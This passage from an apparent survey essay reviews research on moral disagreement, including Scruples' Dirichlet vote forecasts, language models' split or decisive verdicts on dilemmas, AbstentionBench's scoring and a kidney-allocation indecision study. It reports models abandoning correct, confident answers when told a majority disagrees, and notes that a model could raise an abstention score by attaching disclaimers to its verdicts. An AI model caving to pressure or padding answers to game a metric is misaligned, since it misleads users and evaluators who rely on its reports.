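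Scruples first fits one Dirichlet distribution to all the posts to describe how opinion varies between them. For each post, it then adds the vote count for each label to the distribution's parameters, which gives a range of plausible shares for the whole community. Finally, it draws thousands of sets of shares from this range, scores each against the actual votes, and averages the scores. The second step matters because most posts have few votes. For example, if the prior is Beta(1,1), which treats every share as equally likely, seven votes to none give Beta(8,1). The mean of that distribution is 0.89, so seven unanimous votes don't prove that the whole community agrees.

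Assigning equal probability to all five labels gives a score of 1.609 on the Anecdotes, where lower is better. The best model, a version of the language model RoBERTa, scored 1.030, and the oracle's estimated score is 0.742. On the Dilemmas, equal probabilities score 0.693, the best model 0.566 and the oracle an estimated 0.498. The model came much closer to the oracle on the Dilemmas, which are short pairs of actions, than on the Anecdotes, which are full stories. Lourie and colleagues suspect that the larger gap comes from the difficulty of understanding the stories rather than a lack of basic moral knowledge.

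### Two forecasts with the same average

The softmax gives each label a single probability. Lourie and colleagues point out that a probability of 0.5 could mean either that half the crowd is certain to choose the label or that there is an even chance the whole crowd will.

Scruples distinguishes these cases by skipping the last step of the softmax, which divides each number by the sum. The undivided numbers become the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, usually written α. Dividing each α by their sum still gives the same probabilities as the softmax, but a larger sum now means the network predicts more precisely how the crowd will divide.

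Suppose the dinner gets a score of −0.69 for both "wrong" and "acceptable". The forecast is then Beta(0.5,0.5). If 4.6 is added to both scores, a softmax still gives 0.5, but both Beta parameters are multiplied by about 100, so the forecast becomes Beta(50,50).

Training adjusts the network to make the actual votes as probable as possible. If N people vote, Y_j of them choose label j, and A is the sum of the parameters, the loss is as follows, apart from a term that depends only on the votes:

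loss = −ln [ Γ(A) / Γ(A + N) × ∏_j Γ(α_j + Y_j) / Γ(α_j) ]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and ∏ multiplies the terms for all the labels. The same probability can be worked out one vote at a time. Each vote has a probability equal to its label's parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and then adds 1 to that label's parameter. Under Beta(0.5,0.5), the first "wrong" vote has a probability of 0.5 and a second has a probability of 1.5/2, or 0.75. Under Beta(50,50), the second has a probability of 51/101, or about 0.505, because one vote is little evidence against a firm forecast of an even split.

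| | Beta(50,50) | Beta(0.5,0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share voting "wrong" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least three-quarters of the crowd agree | Almost 0 | 67% |
| Chance that eight voters are unanimous | 1% | 39% |
| Chance that eight voters split four to four | 26% | 7% |
| Average after four more people vote "wrong" | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Beta(50,50) is a confident forecast that the crowd is split. Beta(0.5,0.5) means that the crowd probably leans heavily one way, but the direction is uncertain. Both have an average of 0.5, so a classifier that needs an average of at least 0.75 to give a verdict abstains in both cases. The developer should respond to them differently, because asking four more people would add almost no information in the first case but would often reveal the crowd's verdict in the second.

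Both forecasts are exactly balanced, so neither blank hides a lean toward one verdict. In the second case the crowd probably does have a verdict, but the classifier can't predict it. A more useful program would check the sum of the parameters as well as the average, and print "people disagree about this" or "I can't predict what people think" instead of the same blank.

Ordinary calibration can't show whether a network has learned this difference. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The model is calibrated if half of the X-rays with this prediction lead to casts, whether every scan is ambiguous or half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. One doctor's label per scan can't distinguish these two cases. With two independent labels per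 scan, doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans but none of the clear ones. A moral dataset therefore needs at least two separate votes per action, not just the majority label.

Scruples has enough votes on most posts, but its results don't show that the extra information from the Dirichlet method is accurate. RoBERTa had a cross-entropy of 1.043 on the development posts when trained on majority labels and 1.027 with the Dirichlet method. It also scored 1.027 when trained on the vote shares with an ordinary softmax, so the improvement seems to come from using all the votes. Cross-entropy depends only on the average forecast, so it would be the same for Beta(50,50) and Beta(0.5,0.5), which both have a mean of 0.5.

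Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, recommend using a model's probabilities to represent variation among people and representing the risk of error separately, such as with another model trained to predict mistakes. The Dirichlet method separates the two within one network, using the distribution's average to represent variation among people and the sum of its parameters to represent the risk of error.

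### Language models and divided votes

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) tested whether small language models could match the votes in Scruples. They reduced the five labels in the Anecdotes to "right" and "wrong", a simplification they acknowledge, and compared the models' probabilities with the human votes before and after fine-tuning on Scruples. An even guess between two answers has a cross-entropy of 0.693.

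| Model | Dilemmas, before | Dilemmas, after | Anecdotes, before | Anecdotes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.7316 | 0.6991 | 0.6971 | 0.6501 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.7088 | 0.6999 | 0.6695 | 0.6654 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7431 | 0.6837 | 0.8527 | 0.6010 |

On the Dilemmas, all three models did worse than an even guess before training, and only Llama beat it afterwards. The paper's text gives Mistral's score after training as 0.6699, which would also beat the guess, but the 1.26% reduction in the table fits 0.6999. The text also reports some Dilemmas scores as Anecdotes results. RoBERTa's older score of 0.566 was much better than any of the new models' scores on the Dilemmas. The prompt may have contributed to this gap, since the models had to identify the less ethical of two actions by answering "yes" for the first and "no" for the second.

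One pair of actions was posting amateur work on a piano forum and being angry with a boyfriend for not trusting the speaker. In the human vote, 80% named the second action as less ethical. GPT-4o gave that answer a probability of 99.8%, and Senthilkumar and colleagues say that the model excelled. But its cross-entropy on this pair is 1.25, which is worse than an even guess and slightly worse than the 1.18 for Llama, which gave 75% to the wrong action. GPT-4o picked the majority's answer but scored poorly because it gave almost no probability to the minority's.

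Newer and larger models had similar trouble. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum, keeping only the votes that blamed either the poster or the other party. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human votes, then compared the shares of "acceptable" answers. Models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas, the share for OpenAI's models differed from the human share by 0.34 on average. A model that always gave the same answer to an evenly divided dilemma would be off by 0.5. Even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

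### Showing people the split

Chen and colleagues, whose Reddit data showed that the minority is sometimes more certain than the majority, also tested how people react to learning about a split. Their 2,159 participants each read two of the 135 dilemmas, decided whether the author was at fault, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see how Reddit users had voted, how many commenters on each side sounded certain, both, or neither, but no one saw any arguments. The participants then judged the same dilemmas again.

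The researchers counted a judgment as weakened if the person switched verdicts or became less confident, and as strengthened if the person kept the verdict and became more confident. The last column leaves out people who were already at the top of the confidence scale.

| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty on each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
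| The split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Among participants who saw only the split, 27.3% of judgments weakened when the person was in the minority, compared with 7.9% when the person was in the majority. Chen and colleagues suggest that allies who feel certain may help a minority resist this pressure, but the direct comparison gives little support for that. When people in the minority saw both the split and how certain each side was, 18.1% of judgments weakened if their own side was at least as certain as the other and 20.3% if it was less certain, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

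The experiment couldn't measure how many people the split left undecided, because participants had to choose a verdict both times and the confidence scale had no midpoint. One person wrote that a nearly even vote "leaves me a little uncertain either way", but the study could record this only as lower confidence or a changed verdict. The researchers had also dropped the INFO votes and deliberately chosen many divided dilemmas, so the effects may differ in size on ordinary posts.

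The results also cast some doubt on the estimate of the best possible score in Scruples, which assumes that people vote independently. Forum users can read earlier comments before they vote, although the comments appear below the reply box. If some users follow the majority, the votes will be more united than their separate opinions. The estimated oracle score will then be too good, and no model could match it.

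### Acting on a 70/30 split

Suppose a well-calibrated classifier predicts that 60% of people would call skipping the dinner wrong and 40% would call it acceptable. This fully answers the question of how people would vote, although it can look like a refusal to take sides. The forecast reports other people's verdicts and is not itself a verdict on the dinner, just as an election official's announcement of a 60 to 40 result is neither a vote nor a sign that the official is undecided.

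The forecast also doesn't establish whether skipping the dinner is wrong. Talat and colleagues argue that average opinion is a poor substitute for a system of ethics, because people work out ethical questions through open-ended debate. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

Fraser and colleagues mention forecasts of vote shares as a possible improvement on Delphi's single labels, but ask how a machine should act on them. If 70% of people think an action is right and 30% think it is wrong, a machine that follows the majority would do the same thing as if the split were 99 to 1. Following the majority can also lead to bad policies. They cite a survey in which most people preferred that a self-driving car hit overweight people rather than athletes.

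The machine could instead perform the action 70% of the time, but then it would treat identical cases differently for no moral reason. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which recommends comparing models with the full range of human answers, accepts that such randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. Chow's rule doesn't help either, because it requires the probability that a verdict is correct, and 0.7 is the share of people who hold it. A developer who treated the two as equal would be making a substantial moral assumption about the reliability of crowds.

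These objections are convincing for machines that act on their own, but weaker when the forecast goes to a person deciding what to do. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real conflicts between values should be visible when people deliberate, and Russo and colleagues suggest that a range of views is especially helpful to someone facing an ambiguous dilemma. Someone who plans to do what 70% of people think is right may want to know that the other 30% think it is wrong, particularly if a friend affected by the action could be among them. The label "acceptable" would hide this disagreement, and giving no answer would suggest that there was nothing to report.

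However, percentages alone are a limited way to show disagreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* also argues that varied outputs don't ensure a good exchange with the user, who needs to be able to tell whether a system changed its answer for a reason or merely to please. Chen and colleagues found that many people change their judgments after seeing numbers without arguments, but did not show that the new judgments were better. People would have more to deliberate about if they also saw the voters' reasons and the questions that INFO voters asked.

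## Language models asked about ambiguous moral choices

A single language model, like a crowd of people, can give different answers to the same dilemma. Chatbots usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so a model that gets the same question sixty times may choose one action forty times and the other twenty. Researchers often call such a model uncertain. The split can have several causes, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model is undecided.

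In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave 28 language models a survey called MoralChoice. Each scenario has a short description and two possible actions. In 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most annotators preferred one action. In 680 ambiguous ones, neither action is clearly better. For example, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her end her life, and the child can help or refuse. The researchers designed these scenarios to be ambiguous rather than selecting them by a vote. They wrote 100 themselves, used a language model to generate more, and removed duplicates and incoherent examples by hand.

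### Splits within and between wordings

A model's answer can depend on the wording of the question. MoralChoice uses three styles of question, which ask the model to pick a letter, repeat the action it chooses, or compare the two actions. Each style lists the actions in both orders, which makes six wordings. The researchers asked about each ambiguous scenario ten times in each wording, or 60 times in all.

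They define the action likelihood as the total probability of all the replies that express a preference for an action, however the model phrases them. In practice, they estimate it from the share of valid replies that choose the action. The average over the six wordings is the marginal action likelihood. If it is p for one action, the uncertainty of the choice is its entropy:

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

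Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same action, 0.72 if it splits 80 to 20, and 1 if it splits evenly.

The survey also measures how consistent a model is across wordings. It compares the answers under each wording with the average answer, and subtracts the typical difference from 1. With six equally weighted wordings, this comes to:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the average answer − average entropy within a wording)

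The table applies these measures to four imaginary models that are asked the question about the dying mother. In half of the wordings, refusing comes first.

| Model | Refuses when refusing comes first | Refuses when helping comes first | Average | Entropy of the average | Entropy within a wording | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always picks the first action | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
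| Splits evenly every time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never gives a valid answer | Counted as 50% | Counted as 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model that always picks the first action listed and a model that always splits evenly between the two actions have the same average across both orders. Only the model that splits evenly is consistently uncertain about the mother's request, since the other is certain every time and changes its choice only because the order changes.

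The last row follows from a scoring rule. Some models at first declined a small set of questions, so the researchers told them not to reply that a language model can't answer moral questions. They then excluded any remaining invalid replies, and if a model gave no valid answer under some wording, they set the likelihood for that wording to 0.5. A model that never answers therefore gets the same scores as one that splits evenly between the options. If a model declines to answer nine times out of ten and picks the option "refuse" once, it counts as completely certain, because only the valid reply is scored.

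### Which models were uncertain in 2023

Most of the 28 models chose the action that annotators preferred in the clear scenarios, and most split their answers in the ambiguous ones. Models that recognize hard cases would ideally behave this way, but some models split their answers in clear scenarios and some consistently favored one action in ambiguous ones.

Seven models had clear preferences even in ambiguous scenarios, with an average entropy of 0.7, or roughly an 80–20 split. They included OpenAI's GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's PaLM 2. These four each refused to help the mother at least 75% of the time. They were just as consistent about continuing a revolution against an oppressive regime, although some people would be imprisoned or killed. Their preferences across the ambiguous scenarios also correlated strongly with one another (at least 0.75). Scherrer and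 colleagues suspect that training on human feedback gave these models preferences that carried over to cases without a clear answer.

Six very small models were uncertain even in the clear scenarios. Three, all from OpenAI, were fairly certain under each wording but changed their answers with the wording and the order of the options. The other three, from Google and the research project BigScience, split their answers under every wording. Their uncertainty was consistent across wordings, but it can't have been a response to moral difficulty, since they were also unsure about clear cases like the pedestrian. Uncertainty in ambiguous cases shows that a model recognizes ambiguity only if the model is also decisive in clear ones.

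### Newer models and human hesitation

Later models are much more decisive about the same kind of scenario. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, with 60 answers to each. Most models had a strong preference in most scenarios, usually for the action that keeps to a moral rule such as "do not kill". In a subset of 108 scenarios, models from OpenAI and Anthropic split their answers between 40/60 and 60/40 on about 6% of them, compared with 14% for models that anyone can download. The study's newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, also seem to be the newest with published results on these scenarios, so it is unclear whether the models of late 2026 are even more decisive.

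The choice of scenarios may explain some of this decisiveness. Sauter and Schirmer kept only those in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule at stake, so a model could always choose by following the rule. However, 544 of the 680 original scenarios met this condition, so the older models could have done the same in most of theirs.

The researchers gave 20 scenarios to 132 people to find out whether decisiveness was appropriate. People were divided on 12 of them, with between 30% and 70% choosing to break the rule. The researchers then compared the models with the people on two measures. Agreement counts the scenarios on which a model and the people fall into the same category (for breaking the rule, against breaking it, or near an even split). Cross-entropy, which Scruples also uses, compares the exact percentages and penalizes overconfidence.

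| Model | Scenarios in the same category as people, out of 20 | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 | 3.44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o mini had the highest agreement of all 22 models but one of the worse cross-entropies. Llama 2, a small model from 2023, had the best cross-entropy but tied for the lowest agreement. The study probably uses natural logarithms, in which case a program that always answered 50/50 would have a cross-entropy of 0.69, better than any of the 22 models.

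Llama 2 and Mistral were near an even split about as often as people were, but their low agreement suggests that these near-even splits were often on different scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that the two models' indecision is random noise, while Claude 3 Haiku's is closer to human hesitation. With 20 scenarios, the difference between Haiku and Llama 2 is only three cases, so this is weak evidence about either model.

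Llama 2's even splits may also come partly from abstentions rather than hesitation. The study follows MoralChoice in recording 0.5 when a model gives no valid answer under some wording, and Llama 2 had by far the highest share of refusals and invalid replies.

The study's main experiment changed the scenarios in ways that could matter morally. In one scenario, a criminal gang holds hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The variations spell out that killing the leader could prevent further deaths, describe the hostages' terrified screams, or make the hostages the user's own family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models with many near-even splits generally reversed their choices more often. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, which gave the same answer nearly every time to the original scenarios, also reversed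 many of their choices.

### Rewording the same story

People have reason to change their minds when the hostages become their family, but not when someone retells the same events in a different style. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who found that models rarely chose INFO when a prompt offered it, also measured how often changes in style or trivial details alter a verdict. They rewrote 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum behind Scruples and asked four models who was at fault. In some versions they changed a trivial detail, such as the weather, and in others they retold the post in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. In a separate test on 100 unedited posts, they asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it.

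| Model | Posts with differing verdicts in three identical requests | Verdicts changed by trivial edits | Verdicts changed by retelling | Verdicts changed by asking for the explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% |

GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96% of posts, but retelling the story changed about one verdict in six. Repeating a question in the same words can therefore make a model's verdicts seem much more stable than they are. The measured effect of retelling may be somewhat too large because the researchers also adapted the instructions to each style of narration.

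Variation across identical requests helps predict which verdicts will change after a post is edited. The researchers asked for 15 verdicts on each of 200 posts and calculated the entropy of those verdicts. Higher entropy was correlated with a change in verdict after an edit, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the model. This suggests that repeated sampling identifies some, but far from all, of the posts where the considerations are closely balanced.

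The verdict that nobody is at fault was the least stable. It changed after 54% of edits, compared with 9% for the verdict that the other party is at fault. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The original verdict permitted what he had done, but it was so fragile that it is hard to call it the models' considered view.

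Models that write out their reasoning before answering were not much more consistent. Four such models changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers altered only the format of the request. In about 46% of the written reasoning, the model rechecked its conclusion or considered an alternative. When one model did this for a story, the others usually did too. Verdicts agreed across formats 38% of the time for stories that prompted rechecking under all three formats, compared with 76% for stories that prompted none. The reasoning seems to reflect how difficult the case is, but the model still gives a verdict.

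### Confidence that doesn't follow the dilemma

The probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers measure its confidence more directly than repeated answers do. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) read these probabilities from 32 downloadable models, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. The dilemmas covered nine contrasts, such as young against old and more people against fewer, with 1,000 scenarios for each. The models had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2".

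The study divides uncertainty into two parts:

total entropy = conditional entropy + mutual information

Total entropy is the entropy of the model's average choice probabilities across all scenarios. Conditional entropy is the average of the entropies in the individual scenarios, and mutual information is total entropy minus conditional entropy. A model that gives each case a probability of 0.5 in every scenario has a total entropy of 1, all of it conditional entropy. A model that is certain of Case 1 in half of the scenarios and of Case 2 in the rest also has a total entropy of 1, but all of it is mutual information.

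The calculation is the same as in MoralChoice, but it averages over different dilemmas instead of different wordings. Answers that change between dilemmas may simply reflect who is in the road, so they don't show that a model is unreliable the way answers that change with the wording do. Only conditional entropy measures how unsure the model is about individual cases.

Confidence depended much more on the model than on the moral contrast. Most of Google's Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, and Meta's Llama models were usually less so. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are quite uncertain whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both, though their confidence should have differed if it reflected the difficulty of the choice.

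Kwon and colleagues also switched off random parts of the models' attention layers while the models were answering. At the higher of two settings, this brought the overall preferences of 24 of the 32 models closer to people's. The paper presents this as a benefit of reducing overconfidence, but the average conditional entropy hardly changed, meaning that the models were on average about as confident about individual dilemmas as before. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models became more hesitant.

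A model may abandon an answer even when it gave that answer a high probability. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), Kim and Flanigan told nine models that experts or most people favoured an answer, without giving any reasons. The moral questions came from ETHICS and the factual ones from two standard tests of knowledge. When told that a wrong answer was favoured, models abandoned 37.1% of their correct moral answers and 31.8% of their correct factual ones, although two of the nine abandoned factual answers more often than moral ones.

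The gap between moral and factual questions was larger among answers to which the model had given a probability above 0.9, with 41.2% of moral answers and 19.3% of factual ones changing. Low confidence therefore does not seem to explain why moral answers are easier to change. A model that abandons a confident answer when told that a majority disagrees may not have had a settled view. However, deferring to experts can be sensible, and the models could only switch to the opposite answer because the format had no way to express doubt.

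The study's main conclusion is less secure. Kim and Flanigan report that models followed pressure towards the right answer more readily than pressure towards the wrong one on factual questions, but followed both equally readily on moral questions. Before any pressure, however, the models' moral answers matched the ETHICS labels only 50.3% of the time, about as often as coin flips would. If the labels are unrelated to a model's answers, we would expect it to follow pressure towards the label and pressure away from it at equal rates. The result for confident answers depends less on the labels, but if something about the questions confused the models, their answers may have been unusually easy to change.

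### Variation as evidence of withheld judgment

Variation in a model's answers across wordings is poor evidence that the model has withheld judgment. It shows that the model has no stable verdict, but neither does a person who firmly believes whatever the last speaker said, and that person never suspends judgment. A model that refuses to help the mother under one wording and helps her under another has taken a side both times.

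An even split under every wording is better evidence of indecision, especially if the model chooses consistently in clear cases and less consistently in the scenarios people hesitate over. Even then, each answer picks one action. A model could produce the split by imitating a population in which half the people are sure that helping the mother is right and half are sure that it is wrong. It could also treat both actions as permissible and pick one at random, which would itself be a view about the case. On Friedman's account, suspending judgment requires an attitude that represents the indecision, and a list of sixty choices is not enough to distinguish that attitude from these alternatives.

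A decisive answer to a forced choice is poor evidence that a model has reached a verdict, because the model has no other way to respond. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that, when asked about preferences without enough information to settle the answer, rely on predictable assumptions instead of abstaining. For example, they complete a partial list in alphabetical order. A model that always refuses to break a moral rule may similarly be using the rule to settle cases it would otherwise leave open. Models can behave very differently when they don't have to choose. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six models that could pass Moral Machine dilemmas to someone else did so 68 to 100% of the time.

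### AbstentionBench and its definition of abstention

MoralChoice told models not to avoid the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reuses its scenarios in a test where avoiding a direct answer is often correct. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as medical questions that leave out the patient's details. It marks MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios as cases where a model should abstain, and the clear ones as cases where it should answer.

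A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, decides whether each reply is an abstention. For subjective questions, its instructions accept a reply that there is no single objective answer or that the answer is unknown. The reply may also present several perspectives. A direct answer doesn't count if it has no disclaimer and doesn't acknowledge that the question is subjective. Applied to the dying mother's request, these instructions would probably give the following results:

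| Reply | Counts as an abstention? | Takes a side? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't decide whether to help her." | Yes | No |
| "Some people would help her, and others would refuse." | Yes | No |
| "There is no single objective answer to this." | Yes | Not so far |
| "It depends on your values, but I would refuse." | Probably | Yes |
| "I would refuse." | No | Yes |

Only the first of these replies is clearly an abstention. A report that people disagree is compatible with any view of the case, and someone who denies that moral questions have objective answers may still have strong moral opinions. "I would refuse" is the same choice with or without a disclaimer before it, so if disclaimers counted as abstentions, a model could raise its score by adding them to all its verdicts.

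The judging model also makes mistakes. It matched human labels on 88% of a sample of replies and missed 17% of the abstentions. Its instructions include a label for whether the question calls for abstention, with a warning that the label may be unreliable. Seeing this label could bias the model towards finding abstentions in replies to questions labelled as calling for them.

The best of the 20 models, Qwen2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have, averaged over all the datasets. Training models to reason step by step lowered this rate, from 71% to 43% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 66% to 46% for Llama 3.3 70B. These averages mostly cover questions on other subjects, so they don't establish how the models did on moral dilemmas.

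Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning often included doubts, but the model still gave a definite answer. In one example, a question about a sliding ladder left out the ladder's length. The model flagged the omission in its reasoning, tried several possible lengths, and then picked one of the multiple-choice answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's reasoning models similarly rechecked their conclusions about difficult stories and still assigned blame. For a test of withheld judgment, such reasoning is more informative than a count of final answers, because it can show what information is missing or which considerations conflict. But it is also uncertain evidence, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

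*AbstentionOPSD*, a November 2026 study of how to change when reasoning models abstain, still uses AbstentionBench's definition of abstention and gives the judging model the same instructions. A higher score under those instructions can mean that a model leaves more questions open, or only that it adds more disclaimers to its answers.

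## Declining to choose between kidney patients

Disclaimers in free-form replies are hard to interpret, so some researchers offer a third option alongside two choices and count how often people or models take it. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, number of dependent children and number of alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis. The researchers told them that the transplant almost always succeeds and that a patient who doesn't get the kidney will probably die within a year. One group had to pick a patient, while the other could also choose to flip a coin, which the researchers call indecision.

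Anyone who wants a machine to follow people's preferences has to decide how to count the coin flips. In the researchers' example, 16 people must choose between patients X and Y, and X wins 10 to 6. When the same people can flip a coin instead, 4 choose X, 5 choose Y and 7 flip. If each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, Y wins 8.5 to 7.5. But six of the seven people who flipped must have voted for X when they had no coin, so the half votes misrepresent them.

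### What people choose without the coin

In the first of two studies, 62 people who had the option to flip a coin and 60 who didn't saw the same 15 pairs of patients. In every pair, both groups gave more votes to the same patient, who is labeled the majority patient in the table.

| Group | Votes for the majority patient | Votes for the minority patient | Coin flips | Majority share without the flips | Majority share with flips as half votes |
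|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | None | 83.4% | 83.4% |

McElfresh and colleagues tested two hypotheses about how people who flip would vote if they had to choose. If these people would vote like everyone else, leaving out their flips should give the same majority share as the forced vote. If they would choose at random, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient should give that share. The researchers rejected both hypotheses (p < 0.01). Their test treats all 1,830 answers as independent even though each person gave 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

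The forced share of 83.4% is about halfway between the two predictions. If the groups were otherwise alike and the coin only drew votes away from the patients, the people who flipped would have split about 71 to 29 in favour of the majority patient. Many of them seem to have had a preference they chose not to act on, but these preferences were weaker or less common than among the people who voted.

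The counts for individual pairs are even more informative:

| Pair | Majority, with coin | Minority, with coin | Coin flips | Majority, forced | Minority, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 5 | 35 | 54 | 6 |
| 13 | 29 | 4 | 29 | 55 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 13 | 9 | 42 | 18 |
| 11 | 41 | 12 | 9 | 43 | 17 |

Pair 10 had the most coin flips, yet 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. The forced group was much more divided on pairs 4 and 11, but only nine people flipped a coin on each. Across all 15 pairs, the number of flips has almost no correlation with how many people in the forced group chose the less popular patient. A forced vote therefore doesn't show which choices people would rather not make.

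McElfresh and colleagues describe a simple case that may explain the pattern. Two patients are identical, except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who have to choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. They probably do prefer the lighter drinker, but may think that a difference of one drink a week is too weak a reason to decide who gets a kidney. The researchers suggest that surveys that don't offer a coin flip are biased against people who drink more than average, because they record a slight preference as a firm one.

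### Five formulas for indecision

Philosophers usually discuss coin flips in connection with symmetrical dilemmas, where every reason for one option is an equally good reason for the other. In *Sophie's Choice*, for example, a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children he will kill, and says he will kill both if she refuses. Likewise, researchers who model preferences often assume that people are indecisive only when the options are about equal or can't be compared. Kidney patients usually differ in ways that people care about, so McElfresh and colleagues searched psychology and economics for other reasons people might be indecisive and turned each into a formula.

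In these formulas, a person gives a score to each of three responses: choosing patient i, choosing patient j, and flipping a coin. Some random noise is added to each score, and the person gives the response with the highest total. Under a standard assumption about the noise, the probability of a coin flip is the softmax of the scores:

p(flip) = e^S(flip) / (e^S(flip) + e^S(i) + e^S(j))

The formulas differ in how they set the scores. Below, u(i) is how good the person thinks it would be to give patient i the kidney, and λ is a personal threshold. The formula for patient j's score is the one for patient i's with i and j swapped.

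| Reason for flipping | Score for choosing i | Score for flipping |
|---|---|---|
| The difference is small | u(i) − u(j) | λ |
| The difference is large | u(i) − u(j) | 2 × \|u(i) − u(j)\| − λ |
| Both options are undesirable | u(i) | λ |
| Both options are desirable | u(i) | 2 × the lower of u(i) and u(j) − λ |
| The features conflict | The smallest advantage of i over j on any feature | λ |

The small-difference formula expresses the usual assumption. McElfresh and colleagues included its opposite for completeness, although it seems odd to flip a coin when one patient is clearly the better choice. The undesirable-options formula describes behavior like that of shoppers who buy nothing because no product is good enough. People can also avoid choosing between two attractive options because giving up either would be painful. (In the published formula for this case, both options must be above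 λ, and the worse one must be at least as far above λ as it is below the better one.) The last formula reflects a finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir that people have trouble deciding when neither option is better in every way.

Two people with the same values can respond very differently to the same pair of patients. Suppose patient A is 90 and doesn't drink, while patient B is 32 and has two drinks a day. Neither has dependents. Both people subtract 0.05 for each year of a patient's age and 0.5 for each daily drink, and both have a λ of 0.4. Patient B gains 2.9 for being 58 years younger and loses 1.0 for drinking, so B scores 1.9 higher.

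The small-difference formula uses this total, while the conflict formula uses only the feature on which each patient compares worst, which is drinking for B (−1.0) and age for A (−2.9).

| Formula | Score for A | Score for B | Score for flipping | Chooses A | Chooses B | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | −1.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2% | 80% | 18% |
| Conflict | −2.9 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 3% | 19% | 78% |

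The first person will probably give the kidney to B. The second also values B more highly overall, but will probably flip a coin because B is worse in one respect.

If the second person has no coin, the outcome depends on how they decide. McElfresh and colleagues assume that people who would rather flip either return to their scores until they settle on a patient or pick one at random. In this example, the person would choose B 87% of the time by the first method and 58% by the second. Leaving flips out of a vote corresponds roughly to the first method, and counting each flip as half a vote for each patient corresponds to the second. The first study's result was about halfway between the two, which would fit a mixture of both methods.

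If λ is positive, the conflict formula oddly favours a coin flip whenever the patients are equal on any feature, because neither has an advantage on that feature. A person following it would probably flip a coin between an 18-year-old and a 90-year-old who drink the same amount. A negative λ avoids this, but lets a patient win despite being slightly worse on some features.

### The best fit for each person

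In the second study, 132 people who could flip a coin each judged 40 randomly generated pairs, and another 132 judged the same pairs without a coin. McElfresh and colleagues left out 26 people who never flipped. They fitted each formula to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 20. For comparison, they tested a standard choice model, a model that answers at random, and a small neural network.

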